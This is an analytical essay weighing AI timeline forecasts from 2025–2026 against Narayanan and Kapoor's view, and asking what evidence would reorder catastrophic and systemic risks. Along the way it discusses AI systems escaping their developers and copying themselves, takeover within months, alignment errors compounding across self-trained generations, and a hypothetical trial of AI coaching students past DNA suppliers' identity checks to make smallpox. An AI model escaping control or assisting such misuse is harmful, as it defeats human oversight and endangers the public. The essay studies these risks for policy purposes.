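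In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor announced that they would turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which began as a better way to run standard tests on AI agents, into an early warning system. It would show when agents cross the "capability thresholds for transformative real-world impacts" in different fields, and they wanted it to help measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They said that crossing a threshold would be necessary for such impacts but not always sufficient. It would, however, test their claims about barriers outside the technology much more severely.

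That makes HAL a useful test. If agents passed a threshold for handling insurance claims in 2027 and insurers' work had hardly changed by 2032, the barriers to adoption would be as strong as Narayanan and Kapoor say. If most insurers had instead handed their claims over to agents by 2029, the barriers would have been mostly technical. But the announcement named no thresholds, and setting them is the hardest part.

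A leaderboard may also be the wrong way to measure the abilities that matter most. In May 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues wrote that standard tests are effectively impossible for very long tasks, partly because of the cost. They recommended "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give agents one large real task and study the results in detail. Researchers can learn much more this way than from a score, but they learn little about reliability from a single run. And if experts have to judge each case, people who disagree about AI can also disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

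In the Asterisk statement of November 2025, both camps said they were still working on joint indicators that could distinguish their two predicted futures before either arrived, but they gave no list or date. Agreeing on indicators will be hard, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen regard some tests of AI research and engineering as important evidence of how near automated research is, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests measure the job at all. Trials that give an AI system to some workers and not to others would probably suit both sides better, because they measure the effect on real work.

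### What they say shouldn't change anyone's mind

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warned against judging their view by GPT-5, and the warning applies to any single release, good or bad. They suggested that anyone whose view of AI's future shifts because of "a single update to one product" can't have had much evidence for that view.

They also reject user counts as evidence. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. They reply that early users were mostly curious, that growth apparently slowed to another 100 million over the following year, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. Narayanan also wouldn't be impressed if an AI system escaped from its developer and copied itself. He told Cotra that people should assume every model can do this, and that safety shouldn't rely on it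 being difficult.

Each of these exclusions is reasonable on its own, but they are hard to reconcile with his answer about the assistant. A company would presumably release a personal assistant that suddenly worked, and he said that it would be a big shift even if the barriers fell for only one application. So one release could change his mind, provided that it was reliable in real use. He and Kapoor reject inferences from a high or low test score, or from general excitement.

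A more serious charge is that no evidence could refute their view. In the guide they wrote that their core thesis is a way of understanding how AI affects society, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have". They added that the thesis looks "almost tautological" to the many readers who already share that understanding. Two months later they agreed that strong AGI within a decade would show that their view had failed or was no longer useful. But they also think that people might not know whether anyone had built AGI, even afterwards, which would make its arrival a poor test of their view.

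Proponents would reply that their view concerns impacts, and that impacts can refute it. There is some evidence for keeping impacts separate from capabilities, since someone who predicts the next model correctly may still be badly wrong about what people will do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 *What 2026 looks like* eerily accurate, but they say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded.

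I think the charge of irrefutability is overstated. It is wrong about the economy, because the loss of millions of office jobs within two years would plainly refute the prediction of slow change. But such evidence comes only after the harm. That is tolerable for unemployment, which a government can partly repair. It is much worse for a catastrophe, where the ranking matters most, because a government would need the evidence beforehand.

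The claim that "technology affects society through a long chain of causes" is nearly a tautology, so it is hard to refute but too weak to show which risks should come first. To support their ranking, Narayanan and Kapoor need stronger claims about control, persuasion and the balance between attackers and defenders, and evidence can refute those.

### Evidence that would reorder the risks

Narayanan and Kapoor do not name evidence in any of these statements that would make them rank catastrophic risks above systemic ones. They say what would change their view of AI's speed and, occasionally, of a particular policy. The ranking is a separate question, and readers have to infer how those changes would affect it.

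| Evidence | What they say would follow | Likely effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies let AI manage teams and spend money | Narayanan's views would "substantially change" | Unclear, since sudden change could worsen both kinds of risk |
| A general assistant works reliably | A significantly different evaluation | Unclear, and job loss might come sooner too |
| AI far outdoes trained people at persuasion | Control becomes harder | Favours putting loss of control higher |
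| Stronger AI helps attackers more than defenders | A reason to consider slowing down | Favours putting misuse higher |
| AI can guide novices in making smallpox | Possibly a pause, under conditions | Favours putting catastrophic misuse higher |

The last row comes from an exchange between Cotra and Narayanan. She asked him to imagine a randomised trial in which AI talked ordinary high school students through making smallpox, including how to order DNA fragments and get around suppliers' identity checks. She asked whether he would then support a pause in AI development until governments had closed the gaps. He hoped earlier tests would reveal the danger in advance, and he preferred controlling the materials to pausing. When she insisted that the result might come without warning, he accepted that "some version of a pause" could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and a pause would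 keep the ability from attackers.

That second requirement is difficult to meet. A pause at the leading companies would do little if attackers could download a model nearly as good, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that downloadable models are at most a few months behind. The trial could therefore convince him that the danger was extreme without convincing him that a pause would help, so we couldn't infer from his answer about the pause how he would then rank the risks.

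The way they classify pandemics complicates this further. Narayanan told Cotra that the world was in a terrible position on pandemics even without AI. In the 2025 essay, he and Kapoor argued that if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, that would no more make bioterror an AI risk than an internet risk, since the internet also contains information about such weapons. They want governments to spend heavily on the danger whatever its cause. Someone could thus agree with them that engineered pandemics deserve more money than inequality does, and still rank systemic harms first among AI risks, because they don't count much of the pandemic danger as an AI risk. The smallpox trial would test that classification. If students could do with AI what they couldn't do with a search engine, it would be hard to keep treating AI as just another source of information.

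Proponents are less specific about misalignment. They call the catastrophic version speculative and say that research could show whether its assumptions hold, but they don't say which result would settle it. Narayanan said in 2025 that if no warning came before a disaster, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't made enough of the right measurements. He also said he couldn't accept a case for drastic policy unless its supporters proposed something measurable in the real world, since otherwise it would resemble a demand to prepare for aliens who might land tomorrow. Cotra's proposal to look inside the companies met this condition, and he supported it.

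Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen publish dates, so they have a different answer to what would change their minds. Their median forecasts for strong AGI moved later during 2025, which they attributed to events and to improvements in their model. Second Thoughts reported their estimate that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If that pace continued, the events the story describes for December 2027 would happen around May 2029.

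In the same post, the group estimated that AI's speedup of AI software research was only 17% of what it had predicted for that point. The whole scenario depends on that speedup, so this gap should count against it more than a delay of a year or two in everything else. The figure may have changed since, as the group later shortened its forecasts again.

Kokotajlo's group could move its forecast for strong AGI from 2030 to 2040 and still expect a fast takeoff once AGI arrived, although Lifland thinks that later automation would make a slower takeoff more likely. By the group's own reasoning, the evidence that should most weaken its view would be AI systems that do nearly all the work of AI research without speeding up progress much. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's predictions about timing are easier to check than Narayanan and Kapoor's, but neither side has said what observation would make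 it reverse its ranking of the risks.

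## Which forecasts would reverse the ranking

Most forecasters predict when AI will reach some level of ability, and few say which risks should come first. The ranking would reverse, putting catastrophic risks first, if powerful AI arrived early and then improved faster than people could strengthen external controls on it. An early arrival alone wouldn't reverse it, because a slow takeoff would still leave people decades to improve those controls. A similarly fast takeoff in 2060 would also reverse the ranking, but governments would have a generation to prepare.

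### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and calculated that at this rate the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

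In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their forecasts only slightly more, but they had changed their method. They used to extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI could finish, although nobody knew what length would amount to an Automated Coder. Now they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, assuming that the gain (the productivity multiplier minus one) doubles at regular intervals. If AI made engineers twice as productive and the gain doubled every six months, they would be three times as productive after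 six months, five times after a year and nine times after 18 months.

A much larger revision came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level.

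Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR is quite uncertain.

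Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030.

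A year earlier, in the Asterisk statement, Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Members of the AI 2027 camp now think there may be an even chance that AI could automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, which would come close to the statement's definition of strong AGI. The two camps therefore no longer share even their short-term expectations.

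The revision depends heavily on METR's numbers. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, a 1.7-fold speedup by November had less than a 4% chance. Either the model was badly wrong or the measurement is too high, and the second possibility deserves some weight. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had increased by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.2 to 2.6.

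Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas to pursue, gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028. The runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027. The dates seem broadly consistent, but most of these methods use data from one company, so a flaw in that data would affect them together. The group says it published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though it thinks these are very unlikely to change its main conclusions.

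### Other dates

In May 2026, before METR's study, Clark put the chance that a leading AI model could train its own successor without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. He preferred the later date because AI's lack of radically new ideas might still hold it back. He said that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that people must fix.

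OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI claimed strong progress in November. Unlike a forecast, the 2028 goal is a target that the company can change, and its audience includes investors and recruits.

Larger groups of forecasters gave later dates. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are forecasters with strong track records. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical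 occupation.

That definition explains part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since AI might excel at AI research well before it could do most other jobs. Both forecasts could be right only if automated research took two decades to produce AI that could do the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such a delay, but Lifland's group expects AI that can do all white-collar work very soon after automated research.

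### Forecasts without a takeoff

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have often underestimated it. He wrote this two months before METR's study came out.

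In November, Naam replied to this sort of evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. The length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. He thinks standard tests mislead because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

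METR and Naam could both be right. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) quotes METR as finding that the rate of improvement on "well-specified tasks" doubled, and Naam objects that much real work isn't well specified. They also studied different companies, because Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Settling how far they disagree would take a study of loosely specified research work at Anthropic, with published figures.

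Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises further arguments from both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because persistence with ideas that people never got round to trying leads to progress in both. In mathematics, AI went very quickly from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems. The comparison is plausible for AI research that a computer can check quickly, but less so for experiments that take weeks of computing time.

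Narayanan gives no date, but in his note on Anthropic's automation chart he predicted that even completely automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs wouldn't cause a discontinuity, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He pointed out that many companies now let AI write almost all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that users have better software. He also noted that individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. If researchers all consult the same few models, their ideas would become more alike, which might make this worse.

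| Forecast | What happens | When or how likely | Type of forecast | Would it put catastrophic risks first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Early date, with a takeoff soon after | Yes, if outside controls fail |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | Early date, with a takeoff | Yes, if outside controls fail |
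| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 | Early date, with a takeoff likely | Yes, if outside controls fail |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI trains its own successor without people | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Early date | Not by itself |
| OpenAI, restated November 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target date | Not by itself |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | Date | Not by itself |
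| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI on a demanding definition | Median 2050 for experts, if before 2100 | Late date | No |
| Naam, September 2026 | Self-improvement sustains itself | Only if the loop were 5–10 times stronger | No takeoff soon | No |
| Narayanan, September 2026 | AI does nearly all specified tasks | No date | No jump | No |

Naam's forecast supports putting systemic risks first, but that ranking may not stay right. Introducing Naam's September essay, the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an explosion happened in 2027. If so, slower progress would give people more years to build controls, but those controls would eventually have to contain AI far more capable than any human.

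### What has to follow the date

Narayanan lists six steps that people tend to confuse: handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. A forecast of one step isn't a forecast of the next. Clark's date is for automating the whole process of building a model. For the ranking to reverse, that process would also have to speed up a great deal, and the resulting systems would have to escape the controls around them.

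Clark gives a reason to worry about that last step. Suppose a method of aligning AI works 99.9% of the time, and each system uses it to train the next. If the errors accumulate, the method works about 95% of the time after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. A company that built a new generation every month would take four years to reach the fiftieth, while one that built a new generation every three days would take five months. Both would lose the same amount of reliability, but the first would have many more chances to notice. Real errors might not accumulate this way, since each round of testing could remove some of them.

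Clark expects systemic harm from the same event. If AI remains scarce, someone has to decide who gets to use it, and he doubts that markets would choose well. He also expects companies that own many computers and employ few people to take over a growing part of the economy. So even if his forecast came true, a government might not be able to tell from it which of the two dangers to address first.

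In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input into its own production, from a stronger kind. He thinks people now treat any use of AI to improve AI as the start of a catastrophe. But he agrees that nobody should let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws against it. The distinction is useful, although his employer would benefit from rules that spare ordinary AI-assisted research. METR found that people at Anthropic still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, so the speedup there is weak recursion so far. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

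Forecasters who predict a loss of control come closest to predicting a reversal. Zvi lists several events that people mean by AI timelines, from the arrival of some capability, through the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, to a visible takeover. The ranking should change well before the point of no return, because work on catastrophic risk is useless after it. Lifland said he was very worried that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months. According to Zvi, Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

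These are judgements by well-informed people, and there is no record of similar predictions to check them against. Some people also use "losing control" to mean extinction, while others mean something closer to gradual disempowerment, as an OpenAI employee complained in the same discussion. Zvi thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return in 2027, though he considers it unlikely, and he thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report.

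### A break-even chance

A government unsure which forecast is right needs to know how likely a takeoff must be before catastrophic risks deserve priority. That threshold depends heavily on how valuable work on systemic harm would be during a takeoff. In this example, a world is fast if a takeoff outruns the controls outside AI systems, and slow otherwise. The following numbers are invented to show the structure of the decision and are not estimates.

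| Where the next unit of effort goes | Value in a slow world | Value in a fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic harm | 10 | 5 |
| Catastrophic harm | 2 | 50 |

If the chance of a fast world is p, effort on systemic harm is worth 10(1 − p) + 5p on average, and effort on catastrophic harm is worth 2(1 − p) + 50p. The two are equal when p is 8/53, or about 15%, and catastrophic risks come first above that. A government could think a slow world five times as likely as a fast one and still rank catastrophic risks first.

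The threshold is low because the table assumes that effort on systemic harm loses half its value in a fast world. But a takeoff might concentrate power in a few hands, and preventing that would then be one of the most important things a government could do. If effort on systemic harm were worth 45 in a fast world, the threshold would be 8/13, or about 62%. If it were worth more than 50, systemic risks would come first no matter how likely a takeoff was.

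The 50 is just as uncertain. If a takeoff begins in a year, research that starts now may produce little in time. Suppose effort on catastrophic harm were worth only 10 in a fast world, and effort on systemic harm were again worth 5. The threshold would again be about 62%. A very early takeoff can make catastrophe more likely and ordinary research on it less useful. That is a reason to try a different kind of work, such as slowing development, before deciding that work on catastrophic harm isn't worth doing.

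The published forecasts don't give p, but combining them shows how much it depends on assumptions. Clark gives about a 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion, if AI did all the research, at 30% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives 18% to 36%, which falls between the 15% and 62% thresholds. If outside controls had a 50% chance of surviving such an explosion, p would be 9% to 18%, a range that includes the 15% threshold. These estimates are crude because the two forecasts concern different events. Still, someone who accepts both forecasts could rank the risks either way, depending on whether they trust the controls and how much they fear concentrated power.

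### The objection to using probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this whole exercise, since they argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". The AI Futures Project's forecasting record gives this some support. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years in less than three months, after one organisation published a single study. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a government that had based its budget on the August median would have had to redo it in November.

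Their objection also applies to the other numbers in the table, because a policy's consequences are uncertain in direction as well as size. They think that limiting who can obtain powerful AI might increase catastrophic risk, for example by making everyone rely on a few models with the same weaknesses. In that case, some efforts to prevent catastrophic harm would have negative value whatever the estimate of p. They add that cost-benefit calculations become absurd if extinction counts as an infinite loss.

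The usual reply is that nobody can avoid weighing the possibilities. A parliament that spends its only free month on inequality has acted as though a takeoff were unlikely, or as though nothing it did about a takeoff would help. With the first set of invented values, it has treated the chance as below 15%. Its decision implies an estimate even if nobody writes one down, and an unwritten estimate is harder to challenge.

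Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They call this robustness. A parliament doesn't need a probability to choose a policy that is good in both worlds. But it still has to divide money among the robust policies, and some decisions have no robust option. The reply is right about those cases, though Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that a precise figure would give a false sense of security.

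### Four groups of resilience policies

Since some measures against one danger aggravate the other, they don't think compromise between the two camps would work. Instead they sort resilience policies into four groups:

1. Policies that protect the foundations of society, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Shocks other than AI threaten these too.
2. Policies that build the ability to understand and govern AI. Examples are research on risks, technical expertise in government, transparency from developers and international cooperation.
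3. Measures that limit harm whatever AI becomes. These include early-warning systems, help for software companies and other defenders to adopt AI, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.
4. Measures that would help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They list open release of models, wide access to AI for defence, and several competing regulators in place of a single one.

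They regard the first three groups as "no regret" policies and hope that experts on both sides can support them. For now they would also cautiously pursue the fourth group, but they want governments to be more prepared to change course if AI develops differently.

The first three groups make the ranking matter less than people suggest in public debate. An incident-reporting rule would reveal both a discriminatory hiring system and an agent that had broken into another company. A government could do a great deal in these groups before it had to choose between reducing inequality and preventing an AI takeover. The groups still compete for money, and a government that feared a takeoff would spend far more on early warning than on labour markets.

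The forecasts matter for the fourth group. A company can't take back a model once anyone can download it, whereas competition policy is easier to reverse, at least in principle. So a government that takes the November forecasts seriously, without fully believing them, has reason to delay the irreversible measures first. If AI advances slowly, the delay would hurt smaller companies and defenders by making them wait for better tools, but they could still get them later.

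Preparing to change course also takes time. Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law and set up an agency. If the first clear warning comes 24 months before AI escapes control, the government has six months to spare. If the warning comes only six months before, as the most alarmed forecasters now think possible, the government is a year late. It could reduce the delay by passing the law in advance and specifying what event would activate it. Narayanan and Ball expect a much slower future than Lifland's group does, yet both regard AI that develops its successors without real human oversight as something to regulate. The start of such development would be a more natural trigger than a date or a test score, though governments would need access to the companies to detect it.

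Zvi makes the related point that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen after 2027, or if it fails when they don't happen in 2027. He thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is slightly less likely than not to arrive that year. His point is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of robustness, although he would use it to argue for much more drastic action.

### What extra time buys

Longer timelines give researchers more time to make AI safe, but they also leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022) described this trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, when Metaculus users expected AGI by about 2041. He distinguishes state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which build up the longer people are exposed to them, from step risks, which come with a single event, such as the creation of superintelligent AI.

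McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he put the yearly state risk from nature, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers at about 0.003 percentage points. By these estimates, delaying superintelligence by a year would prevent roughly 300 times as much risk as it added.

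The case for delaying AI is weaker when the risks from other new technologies are counted. From Ord's figures, McAleese calculated a risk of about 8% this century from engineered pandemics and other technological dangers, almost as high as Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, this would be about 0.08 percentage points a year. Delay would still reduce the total risk as long as each year of alignment research lowered the AI risk by more than that. But research might eventually lower it by less, and McAleese wouldn't delay for hundreds of years.

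His figure of one point a year is a guess, as he says. He also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would remove the other risks, which ignores the chance that its owner would use it to dominate everyone else. He counts engineered pandemics as a separate danger, although weaker AI systems might already make them easier to cause. If those systems kept spreading, the pandemic risk wouldn't stay constant while superintelligence was delayed.

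McAleese didn't include systemic harm, but much of it behaves like a state risk, because surveillance and concentrated wealth can do more damage the longer they last. A long timeline therefore favours early work on systemic harm. Research on catastrophe can continue for decades alongside that work, although a parliament would have no excuse for neglecting that research altogether.

McAleese's figures give a different result on a short timeline. The risk would have fallen from 50% in 2022 to about 46% in 2026, and one more year of research would bring it to 45%, and ten further years to 35%. That is why people who expect a takeoff in 2027 mostly ask for a pause. Lifland's group wants one across the industry, followed by an international agreement. McAleese warned that chips would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so more groups could afford to build a superintelligence when it ended, and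 small ones might not be able to pay for safety teams. He suggested slowing hardware progress as well, which would require the kind of central control that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.
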